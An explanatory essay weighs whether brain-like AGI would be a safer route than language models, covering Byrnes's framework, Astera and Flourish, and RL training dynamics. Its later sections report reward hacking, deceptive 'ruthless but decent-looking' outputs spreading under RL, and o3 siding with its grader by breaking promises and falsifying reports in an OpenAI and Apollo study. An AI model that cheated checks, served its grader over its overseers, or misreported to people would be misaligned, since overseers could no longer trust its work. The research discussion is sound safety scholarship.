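# Would brain-like general AI be a safer route to transformative AI than language models?

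## What brain-like general AI is and how it differs from a language model

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is general AI that uses the main learning and decision methods of the human brain. Nobody has built it yet. The most capable AI of 2026 is based on large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text and then train further to be useful. Either approach could lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about which would be safer.

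That question is now a practical one because brain-like AI is attracting large investments. In February 2026 the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, put Dileep George, a researcher from Google DeepMind, in charge of an effort to build AGI on the principles of the brain. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) promised over $1 billion over the next decade and said he hopes the resulting AI will be safer and more efficient. A startup named Flourish is trying to match the brain's energy efficiency. Thomas Reardon, who created the Internet Explorer browser, was seeking investors for it in April, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). By June the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish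 reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Both efforts are betting on an approach that trails LLMs on every public measure of general AI.

The most detailed account of what "brain-like" should mean comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised up to 2026). *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) defines brain-like AGI by its abilities and the methods behind them. People, and societies of people, can invent language, science and technology from nothing and complete large projects because of some set of algorithmic tricks in the brain. A brain-like AGI would do the same kinds of things using the same tricks, whether engineers copied them from neuroscience or discovered them independently.

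Byrnes sets a high bar for "general" in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. The example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without any human stepping in.

Several other projects borrow from the brain without meeting this definition. Whole brain emulation would copy one particular brain into software by scanning it in detail. The copy would have that person's memories and character, which a brain-like AGI need not have. Brain-like ("neuromorphic") chips are hardware, whereas Byrnes's definition concerns the algorithm, which might run on ordinary processors. Spiking neural networks imitate the brief pulses nerve cells use to signal, but engineers could train such a network to predict text, and it would then behave like a language model. Flourish is harder to classify. The company designs AI architectures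 from neuroscience rather than designing chips, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, which puts it closer to brain-like AGI than a chip maker. Yet its announced goal is low power use, which doesn't indicate how the system would learn or make decisions.

A brain-like AGI may or may not have human drives, because the definition covers how the system learns and chooses but not what it finds rewarding. Confusing brain-like AGI with AI that has human drives is the confusion that matters most for safety.

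### How developers make a language model

An LLM begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network processes a huge amount of human text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If it gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, its error is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. An automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text as its author might have.

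A language model's training data record that somebody wrote the letter "a" at a certain point, and the network learns to write "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks people have stopped noticing how strange it is. The plainer term is imitative learning, which means acquiring behaviour directly from records of what people did or wrote.

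A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. Human raters, or another AI standing in for them, judge the model's answers, and the kinds of answer they prefer earn more reward. This takes far less computation than pretraining. Developers also keep the model close to the pretrained one, sometimes by lowering the reward as its output probabilities move away from those of the pretrained model.

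The latest stage of training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or software that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, usually writing out its reasoning first in a "chain of thought". Attempts that pass the check earn a reward, and training strengthens whatever led to them, whether or not a person would have approached the task that way.

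Byrnes guesses how much of an LLM's skill comes from each stage of training, using the made-up example of a model's chance of correctly proving a difficult theorem. With random weights, the chance is 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and RL on checkable tasks to 30%. Counted in powers of ten, pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. (Byrnes's own headline figure is 99%.) Pretraining surely does contribute the most, but this measure overstates its share of the useful improvement, because most of those 47 powers of ten come from learning to produce readable English at all. A mathematician using the model would care more about the step from 1% to 30%. Byrnes was also writing in 2025, and warned that the estimate would no longer hold if developers scaled up RL on checkable tasks far enough. The contrast between LLMs and brain-like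 AGI is therefore one of degree, and it can change with each generation of models.

### The brain-like design

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a learned model of the world and judges its plans by a learned estimate of how well they will turn out. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have more in common with MuZero than with any LLM, though it would differ from both.

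*Two subsystems*, the third part of Byrnes's series, divides the brain according to which parts start out with knowledge. The learning system takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless noise early in life and become useful as it gains skill and knowledge from experience. This is a narrower claim than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. The genome doesn't supply the learned content, but it still has to specify the wiring plan and the learning rules, much as a programmer must before training a network.

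The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, makes up the remaining tenth or less. Here the genome does supply content, in the form of many specific rules. For example, cold produces goosebumps, and undernourishment produces hunger, lowers fertility, dulls pain and makes food more rewarding. Some rules act on the body directly, such as the one that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is probably a bird of prey. One brainstem circuit detects the shape and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

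Byrnes argues that such a circuit needs its own crude eyesight, even though the mouse has a good visual cortex. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent a swooping bird. An innate reflex therefore cannot be wired to those neurons and needs a second, simpler sensory system whose layout the genome does specify.

The steering system's other main job is to train the learning system, chiefly by sending it reward. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, and the squirrel becomes good at burying nuts because its brainstem rewards burying nuts. Chess and Go programs can likewise share a learning algorithm and differ in what they are rewarded for. Byrnes also notes that the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, accounts for 22% of brain volume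 in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. These figures fit the idea that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system. They would fit equally well if the telencephalon came full of inborn knowledge, so they are weak evidence that the learning system starts nearly blank.

### Reward function and value function

Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between the reward function and the value function. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward signal. In the brain it corresponds roughly to the innate drives, which make pain reduce reward and eating when hungry increase it. In an AI it is code that somebody writes. The value function is the learned estimate of how much reward a thought, plan or situation will lead to. For example, no one is born with a drive to collect banknotes, but adults value them because experience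 has linked them to things that the innate drives reward.

The textbook rule for learning such estimates, temporal-difference learning, is short:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for situation s, r is the reward that arrives, and s′ is the situation that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the agent's surprise, which equals the reward it got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. Repeated corrections spread the estimates backwards from rewards to the situations that tend to precede them.

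Byrnes thinks the brain departs from the textbook in two ways. First, reward in the brain depends on what the animal is thinking, as well as on its situation and actions. Second, the signal that steers thought is a blend. In *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth part of the series, the steering system mostly uses the learned estimate unchanged, but can replace it with its own assessment. An experiment with rats shows why that might be useful. The rats learned that a cue meant a mouthful of disgustingly salty water, and avoided it. When the experimenters made them short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went eagerly to the cue, before they had any chance to learn that salt now tasted good. The learned estimate was still negative, so something else must have overridden it.

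An ordinary decision shows how the parts work together. Suppose a hungry office worker is on the way to the gym. The learned model of the world, located roughly in the cortex, holds a thought such as "I am going to the gym", which combines a plan, a forecast and the next few steps. Hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors take that thought as input and forecast different things, such as pain, a sweet taste or tears. One of them, the value function, forecasts how good the thought is overall. The steering system needs these forecasts because it has no concept of a gym and can only use a short list of quantities specified by the genome. It combines the forecasts with its own readings, including hunger, and rates the thought. The rating is lukewarm, so the thought weakens and is replaced by the thought of going to the café. The forecast of sweetness is high and the worker is hungry,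 so the new thought gets a better rating and lasts long enough for the worker to head to the café instead.

The value function then learns from the visit. Suppose it had valued the café at 2, the pastry delivers a reward of 5, and nothing of note follows. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 2.3, which makes the café slightly more appealing tomorrow. The world model also changes if the queue was longer than expected. Both keep learning for life. An LLM's weights, by contrast, ordinarily stay the same until developers train it again, and what it picks up during a task is held in the text it is processing.

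Byrnes has some direct evidence for the step in which one thought replaces another. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found activity representing positions along one path and then the other before the animal moved. This supports the idea that options are compared in turn, but it doesn't support the scorecard or the override.

An LLM can also "choose" between a gym and a café when asked, but its answer comes mostly from what people have written in similar contexts. A brain-like AGI could read the same internet, but what it read would enter its world model as facts about what people say and do. Whether it then acted as they do would depend on its value function, and ultimately on its reward function. Byrnes compares this with human imitation, which is selective. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if an admired friend does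 it than if someone they despise does.

### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes presents most of this as "things that I believe right now", and adds that neuroscience never has a consensus. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis. By Byrnes's rough count, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly accepts that the cortex learns from scratch, and Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would probably accept most of the hypothesis. George now runs Astera's programme, so this contested theory may have a large budget behind it.

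Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject the idea that the cortex starts nearly blank and works in much the same way throughout, because they hold that the mind contains many specialised modules shaped by evolution. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program would reject it too. Another group accepts that the cortex is a learning machine but thinks evolution has "pretrained" it. A foal walks within an hour of birth, and they think its learning circuits are already partly trained when it is born. Byrnes replies that newborn behaviour has little to do with the cortex, and that separate reflexes in the brainstem can explain the foal's walking. Both accounts fit the foal's behaviour, so choosing between them requires evidence about what the newborn cortex is doing.

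In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate whether the brain "computes" thought at all. An engineer doesn't need to settle that question, since a program inspired by the brain may work however the brain itself works. The dispute over whether the cortex starts out blank matters more for design. If Byrnes is right, human motives trace back to a compact set of innate circuits, which a builder can keep, drop or replace. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, part of what makes people behave like people lies in the cortex itself, and changing the reward function would neither remove it nor supply it.

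### The choices on offer

Funders, laboratories and governments could try to speed up brain-like research, as Astera is doing, or they could leave it alone. They could slow it by withholding money, keeping results unpublished or passing laws. Or they could do its safety work first, which for Byrnes means learning how to write a reward function that does not produce an AI indifferent to human welfare, and finding out how the brain's social instincts work. Some of these options can be combined. For example, a funder can pay for safety work and leave the rest of the field alone. Choosing among the options based on risk is a form of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

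Whether brain-like AGI would be a safer route than LLMs depends largely on four of its properties, all of them uncertain. Its motives might resemble human ones, or they might be whatever resulted from the reward function its builders wrote. It might be easier or harder than an LLM to interpret, that is, to find out what it is computing and why it acts as it does. It might arrive gradually, leaving time to study weak versions, or it might go within months or less from modest importance to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. And it might need so little computing power that a great many groups could build or run it, including some that nobody would trust with it.

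## The case for speeding up brain-like AI

The Astera Institute argues for brain-like AI on grounds of safety as well as performance. When McCaleb announced George's appointment, he described the goal as "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", where "aligned" means having goals in line with human values. Two months earlier, Astera (2025) had promised a further $600 million or more over ten years for research on the brain itself. Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for work on how the brain recognises faces and objects, leads that programme, and her team and George's are meant to share results.

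McCaleb argues that today's models plan poorly over long sequences of actions, don't learn continuously, and need huge datasets where a person needs a few examples. McCaleb also considers them unsafe, because nobody knows how to build a system whose goals will hold in situations it didn't encounter in training, or can reliably tell why a model makes the decisions it does, which makes failures hard to predict or prevent. These safety criticisms have held up better than the one about planning, since LLM agents can now carry out much longer projects than they could when McCaleb wrote.

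McCaleb told Forbes that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked more like a brain than of understanding an "abstract mathematical thing" that ends up "very alien" (QOSHE, *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint*, 2026). George hopes for architectures that are more transparent, controllable and efficient than today's.

Tsao's research suggests how making an AI more like the brain might make it easier to interpret. Her hypothesis, as Astera presents it, is that the brain assembles its picture of the world from elementary units according to rules, much as a speaker assembles sentences from words and grammar. The team plans to record many neurons at once across a wide range of sights and behaviours, and to derive a candidate code from the recordings. It will then stimulate neurons in patterns based on the code and test whether this produces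 the predicted perceptions. If it does, researchers would have something like a dictionary for the brain's internal states, which they might also be able to use to read an AI that shared the code. Nobody has shown that an AI could use such a code.

A dictionary of this kind would show how an AI represents the world, but it wouldn't make the AI want what people want. A good swindler, for example, understands exactly how the victim thinks and perceives but doesn't share the victim's goals. Astera tends to blur this distinction. In its 2025 announcement, it hopes for AI "naturally aligned with human cognition", and McCaleb writes of systems aligned with how humans think and perceive.

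Astera's research agenda, *Neuro-AI*, has the same emphasis. It lists six groups of questions, on continuous learning, rare rewards, planning, counterfactual reasoning, layered world models and the efficiency of the neocortex. The question about rewards is how an agent works out which of its actions earned them, and the list doesn't include what the rewards should be. In Byrnes's terms, the agenda covers the learning system but leaves out the steering system, where he thinks motives originate. An Astera researcher might defend the omission by arguing, like Jeff Hawkins, George's former co-founder at the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, that an intelligent machine has no drives unless its designers add them.

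Astera does pay for safety work. Its largest effort is Simplex, a group developing a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally. Simplex is now applying its methods to the most advanced models, so the work could make LLMs safer too. Astera also employs Byrnes, who thinks researchers should solve the problem of motives before they work out the brain's learning algorithm.

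Astera also makes a more cautious argument than McCaleb's, one that doesn't assume brain-like AI is safer. Its earlier statement, *AGI Program*, argues that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others, and that learning whether a particular brain-like AI is much safer or much more dangerous would be valuable if the knowledge moved the field in a safer direction. Astera's *AI Safety* keeps that reasoning. This is a good argument for research, but a weaker one for speed. If the AI turned out to be more dangerous, Astera would already know a good deal about how to build it, and it plans to publish its results. It does promise to weigh the harms before releasing code or findings. Its leaders take those harms seriously, and Astera's *Neuro & AGI* accepts "a real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about.

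### Flourish and other companies

Flourish has half of Astera's AGI money, but in the accounts given by Bloomberg, The Next Web and SiliconANGLE, it argues for brain-like AI on grounds of efficiency and doesn't make the safety argument. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. SiliconANGLE reports the company's estimate that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. Flourish hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. The Next Web, considering training runs that draw megawatts, puts the gap in the thousands.

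Reardon and co-founder Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, plan an in-house neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. Its subjects will include cortical columns, small repeating groups of neurons that may be basic units of processing. They expect a breakthrough within five years, and before then they want to put a model that learns continuously onto consumer devices. Continuous learning would bring Flourish closer to brain-like AGI than meeting its energy target would, but the model could then change after its makers had tested it. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion before it had a product, which suggests they see commercial promise in brain-inspired AI but isn't evidence that they think it is safe.

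The views of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, are closer to Astera's. His new laboratory, AMI, has raised $1 billion to develop world models, according to QOSHE. He believes engineers can already see how to give such systems docile motives. A learned world model is one part of the brain-like design. A laboratory can build one without copying how the brain learns or what it rewards, so AMI's success wouldn't show much about the safety of brain-like AGI as a whole.

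### Neuroscience for safer AI

Many neuroscientists want their field to help make AI safer. People often take support for this work as support for building brain-like AGI, which is a different project. The fullest survey of the safety work is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of more than 100 pages for neuroscientists and funders.

Its fifteen authors take humans as a model because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly endangering themselves, grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The authors argue that evolution built into the brain strong constraints on behaviour that let people learn from a society and live in it. If researchers understood those constraints, they might transfer them to AI. The result would be a humanlike intelligence,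 a kind people have long experience of dealing with.

Humans also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a naive copy of the brain's architecture would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and that even copying an exemplary person would raise hard questions about identity and values. They propose copying the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation, but not the known faults. This works only if the good and bad traits have separable causes. If the same circuits produce loyalty to friends and hostility to outsiders, an engineer can't copy one without the other.

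The roadmap sorts safety problems with a framework that DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs, specification means getting a system to do what its designers meant, and assurance means being able to check that it does. The roadmap then reviews eight lines of research. The right-hand column below shows which kind of system could most directly use the results of each.

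| Line of research | What researchers would do | Most direct use |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering the senses | Train networks to predict neurons' responses, then copy what makes natural perception hard to fool | Existing AI |
| Embodied digital twins | Train models on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, and give them virtual bodies | Brain simulation |
| Biophysical models | Simulate a brain in detail from its wiring and recorded activity | Brain simulation |
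| Cognitive architectures | Scale up models that treat thought as probabilistic reasoning | A new kind of AI |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Train existing models further, using recordings from brains | Existing AI |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on evolution, to build in guardrails | A new kind of AI |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what the brain's learning tries to minimise and what it rewards | Brain-like AGI |
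| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study artificial networks with tools made for brains | Existing AI |

The work on the senses is among the most concrete. Someone can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person would notice, and an image-recognition network will confidently label it a microwave. Developers can train networks to resist such changes, but this takes a great deal of computation. The most robust networks on one standard set of small images took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, an LLM from 2022, and still did worse than people. The roadmap's alternative is to show animals thousands of images, record how neurons in the visual cortex respond, and train a network to predict the responses. Researchers could then examine how that network works to find out why natural vision is so hard to fool. If they succeeded, cameras, cars and chatbots would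 become safer without anyone building a brain-like AGI.

Detailed simulation looks much less promising in the near term. According to the paper, a solution based on biophysical models alone is probably many years away and would be very wasteful of computation. The paper also gives only lukewarm support to borrowing more interpretability methods from neuroscience. Many of these methods are designed for noisy, partial recordings, whereas an AI researcher can measure every artificial neuron exactly. Some of the most powerful ones suit networks with feedback loops, which many popular AI systems lack. The AI field may already have absorbed most of what neuroscience had to offer, and the paper argues that there is more unexplored promise in using AI's methods to study brains.

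A shortage of data holds back several of the other lines of research. The number of neurons that researchers can record doubles about every 5.2 years with electrical recording and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computation used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Over a decade at those rates, the number of neurons recorded would grow about fourfold with electrical recording and 76-fold with imaging, while AI computation would grow at least 4,000-fold. The authors therefore want large coordinated projects over the next seven years on better recording devices, recordings of natural behaviour, virtual animals, models of neural activity and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. For ordinary academic laboratories, they suggest cheaper work, such as using neural data to make AI more robust. They describe many of the approaches as speculative.

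The roadmap supports acceleration less than its title might suggest. It favours research that improves safety without drastically increasing what AI can do, and a push to build brain-like AGI is by definition meant to increase what AI can do. Inferring the brain's loss functions, the research that bears most directly on a brain-like AGI's motives, comes seventh in a list that runs broadly from the concrete to the conceptual. The roadmap praises Byrnes's programme as prescient, but that programme aims to make brain-like AGI safe, not to build it sooner.

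### The argument, premise by premise

No single advocate sets out the whole case in order. Put together from what Astera and its allies say, with the gaps filled in as favourably as possible, it runs as follows:

1. Developers don't know how to keep ever more capable LLMs safe, and scaling them up won't teach them how. (Empirical.)
2. Engineers can build general AI on the brain's methods soon enough to matter. (Empirical.)
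3. Such an AI would be safer than an equally capable LLM, because people could understand it better, because its goals would be closer to human ones, or both. (Empirical.)
4. Extra money would bring it forward and draw the field towards it, since LLMs have ample funding and the alternatives have little. (Empirical.)
5. The gain in safety would outweigh the harm of brain-like AGI arriving earlier, with less time to prepare. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about which risks are acceptable.)
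6. Funders ought to favour the route that carries the least risk overall. (A value judgement.)

So speed it up.

Few safety researchers would dispute the first half of premise 1. But an unsolved problem with LLMs is a reason to switch to brain-like AGI only if the problem is smaller there, and nobody knows how to guarantee the goals of a brain-like AGI either. Premise 1's support for switching therefore depends on premise 3.

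On premise 2, the brain shows that general intelligence can run on the power of a light bulb, but not how soon engineers can build something similar. Astera's funding runs for a decade, and LLMs may reach AGI well before then. A brain-like system would then be a second dangerous technology instead of a replacement for the first. McCaleb and George, however, doubt that scaled-up transformers (the kind of network behind LLMs) will produce AGI at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees and told Forbes that AGI will take many medium-sized breakthroughs rather than one sweeping one.

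Their doubt about LLMs is a problem for their argument. If LLMs will stall short of AGI, they are less dangerous than premise 1 suggests, and speeding up brain-like research brings forward the first AI that could escape human control. The best reply is that somebody will build that AI eventually, and that a philanthropy with no product to ship is better placed to build it carefully than a company racing for revenue. George makes part of this point, arguing that startups have to worry about their next demonstration and fundraising round. But the reply works only if Astera stays ahead of everyone who reads its papers.

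The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct evidence because no brain-like AGI exists to examine. In its favour, people have thousands of years' practice at predicting and managing other humanlike minds. Against it, Mineault and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that scientists still couldn't say what 85% of the primary visual cortex was doing, even though it is one of the best-understood parts of the brain.

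Brain-like AI is neglected, as premise 4 says. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web. Astera's $1 billion comes to about $100 million a year, or $1 for every $6,500 the four companies plan to spend. This comparison somewhat overstates the neglect, because data centres can run any kind of AI and much of the money pays for serving customers. Even so, Flourish, AMI and Astera's two programmes together have about $3.1 billion, which is less than 0.5% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

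However, a field's neglect only indicates how much a donation can speed it up. The donation's effect on overall risk is roughly how much it speeds up brain-like AGI, multiplied by the change in risk per unit of speedup. Because neglect makes the speedup large, a donation is unusually good if brain-like AGI is safer and unusually bad if it is more dangerous. Astera's argument that the field is underexplored therefore doesn't show that brain-like AGI is safe.

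Advocates discuss premise 5 the least. Someone who accepts everything else could still reject it, arguing that a safer design built in a hurry may be worse than a riskier one that people have studied for years. That person could instead fund, for instance, the roadmap's work on robust perception, which would be useful for existing AI even if nobody ever built a brain-like AGI.

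## The case for staying with language models

Some researchers reject premise 3, the claim that a brain-like AGI would be safer than an equally capable LLM. They would rather build on a system that learned its behaviour by copying people. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training LLMs on human feedback, made a version of this argument in 2023. He considered language-model agents, programs that call an LLM repeatedly to carry out a task in steps, unusually safe for how much they could do.

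Suppose someone asks an LLM agent to organise a conference. At each step the LLM proposes something that a person who understood the goal would approve of, such as emailing a few venues for prices. Because every step is shaped by a guess about what people would do, the agent is unlikely to start on a plan that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a number, so there is no score to exploit. The steps are in words, which helps a supervisor follow them. Christiano added that good agent software gets more out of a weak model. The world could then reach a given level of AI capability with simpler models, which he thought less likely to be deceptive.

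Christiano was comparing these agents with larger models trained end to end, not with brain-like AGI. But RL would shape everything a brain-like AGI did, so it sits at the far end of the same scale. In 2023, Christiano argued that faster progress on agents would probably be mildly good, but that nobody should pursue it as a way to improve safety.

LLMs also have practical advantages. Companies release them in a series of public steps, so outsiders can study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Most safety research also already applies to them, including training on human feedback, interpretability, and "control" (measures that stop an untrusted AI from doing damage). But Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, commented on *Foom & Doom 2* that all three could carry over to a MuZero-like system, which would probably include an LLM. If so, researchers would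 lose less of their work by switching to brain-like AI.

### What an LLM inherits from people

The main argument for LLMs is that most of their behaviour comes from imitative learning. People's desires, habits and norms shaped the text that a model learns to continue, so the model learns to behave in ways that fit those desires, habits and norms. For example, a person in human writing who has been kind for several pages rarely betrays someone as soon as they could gain from it, so an LLM continuing that writing will rarely produce such a betrayal.

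A brain doesn't pick up habits this directly, because its predictions about other people concern sights and sounds, while its own actions are commands to its muscles. In Byrnes's example, someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queueing gets it within a few minutes, and that nobody minds. This doesn't make the watcher want to queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people would also feel some urge to do as others do, but Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives. A brain-like AGI without those drives could use its knowledge of manners to be agreeable or to deceive.

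Kind behaviour is therefore better evidence of good intentions in an LLM than in a brain-like AGI. Someone who meets a kind stranger can usually assume that the kindness isn't part of a scheme, and Byrnes thinks the same assumption is reasonable for an LLM that mostly imitates such people. The concession is notable because Byrnes is a pessimist, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90% in a February 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Byrnes has also written that a model trained only by pretraining would be safer than a brain-like AGI, but doubts that such a model could be AGI.

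Language models also seem to have inherited common sense about what people mean. Safety researchers used to worry that an AI asked for paperclips would take the request literally and wipe out humanity to build paperclip factories. Matthew Barnett, a researcher quoted in *Foom & Doom 2*, pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what he meant and could tell moral from immoral actions fairly reliably. He took this as evidence that getting an AI to identify human values is easier than the early pessimists had suggested.

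One of those pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that LLMs predict people rather than imitate them. He compares an LLM to an actress behind a mask, whose own aims may be nothing like the character's. Byrnes replies that this comparison assumes LLMs predict the way people do. People form an expectation and then decide separately what to do about it, but a pretrained LLM makes no separate decision, because its prediction is its output. This is a good answer for a model fresh from pretraining, but a weaker one after RL, which selects outputs for what they achieve.

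Imitation has its own faults. Much of the training text is fiction, including villains' lines, and a model may generalise from it in ways no person would. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot made death threats, and users still find odd prompts that get models to drop their restrictions. These failures are mostly erratic, though, and a model that schemed patiently against its users over a long period would be a much more serious problem.

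### What reinforcement learning changes

Byrnes concludes that the training after pretraining mostly favours some behaviours learned from people over others. If Byrnes's guesses are roughly right, a pretrained model can already prove a difficult theorem once in a thousand attempts, and later training only has to make that success 300 times as common. The resulting proof would then be one that a mathematician might have written.

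Some experiments support this picture. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can direct different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, and that improving the strategies sometimes matters less than choosing between them. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that keeping only the top 1% of the change RL made to the weights recovered the gains in reasoning. But after long training on unfamiliar puzzles, one small model succeeded every time at some tasks that its original version had never solved, however many attempts it made. It is hard to attribute the behaviour in such cases to human text.

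A small change to the weights can also greatly affect safety. An honest accountant needs to learn very little new about accounting to start embezzling. Similarly, a model could keep nearly everything it learned from people and still become much more likely to cheat.

Developers used to have a commercial reason to limit feedback training. If they pushed a model too hard towards high ratings, it produced nonsense that scored highly, such as one word repeated over and over. Staying close to the pretrained model made the product both safer and better. RL on checkable tasks removed much of that reason, because more of this training makes a model more capable.

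To explain the danger, Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into decent behaviour that stays decent, behaviour that looks decent until the model can gain by misbehaving, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. Suppose that of every 100 responses from a pretrained model, 40 are truly decent, 2 are ruthless but look decent, and 58 are rude or incoherent. Human raters reject the 58 but can't tell the 2 from the 40. After feedback training, nearly every response looks decent, and the ratio of truly decent to ruthless responses is still 20 to 1.

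A program that checks answers rewards success however the model achieves it. If ruthless responses succeed 75% of the time and decent ones 50%, one round of selection lowers the ratio of decent to ruthless responses to about 13 to 1. After eight rounds, most responses are ruthless.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form it is:

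Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a ruthless response and 0 for a decent one, so z̄ is the share of responses that are ruthless. w is the chance of success, and w̄ is its average. In the example, the equation gives a rise in the ruthless share of 2.2 percentage points in the first round, from 4.8% to 7.0%. This can happen without anyone rewarding ruthlessness itself, as long as ruthlessness correlates with success. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with a common RL method, their estimates closely matched how the models' traits changed.

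The equation also applies to good traits. Carefulness will spread if it helps a model pass its tests, and RL gives cheating no advantage if cheating never works. Much therefore depends on the quality of the tasks. Some of the checkable tasks used in early RL were faulty, and a model could pass them by cheating. Byrnes expects developers to fix many of these faults but doubts that they can remove the pressure altogether, since deception or extra resources would nearly always help on a long enough project.

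### Serving the grader

The most detailed evidence that RL can erode an LLM's inheritance comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, studied whether RL was producing "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model acts on what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They examined four versions of o3, saved at different points in an RL run that aimed to raise its abilities. None had received safety training.

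Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the developers. To tell the two apart, the researchers generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers describing a made-up disagreement. For example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is siding with the grader, and the size of the difference between the copies shows how strongly.

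For each of the four saved versions, the team trained 36 such copies, covering three harmless choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during the RL run, whichever party the grader was paired with. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

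The next experiment applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its work only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree, with one favoring task completion and the other favoring honesty. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

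| Version of o3 | Documents had the grader reward finishing the task | Documents had the grader reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. With a grader that supposedly valued honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. But before it was shown any documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so its good behaviour depended on the grader's supposed values. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

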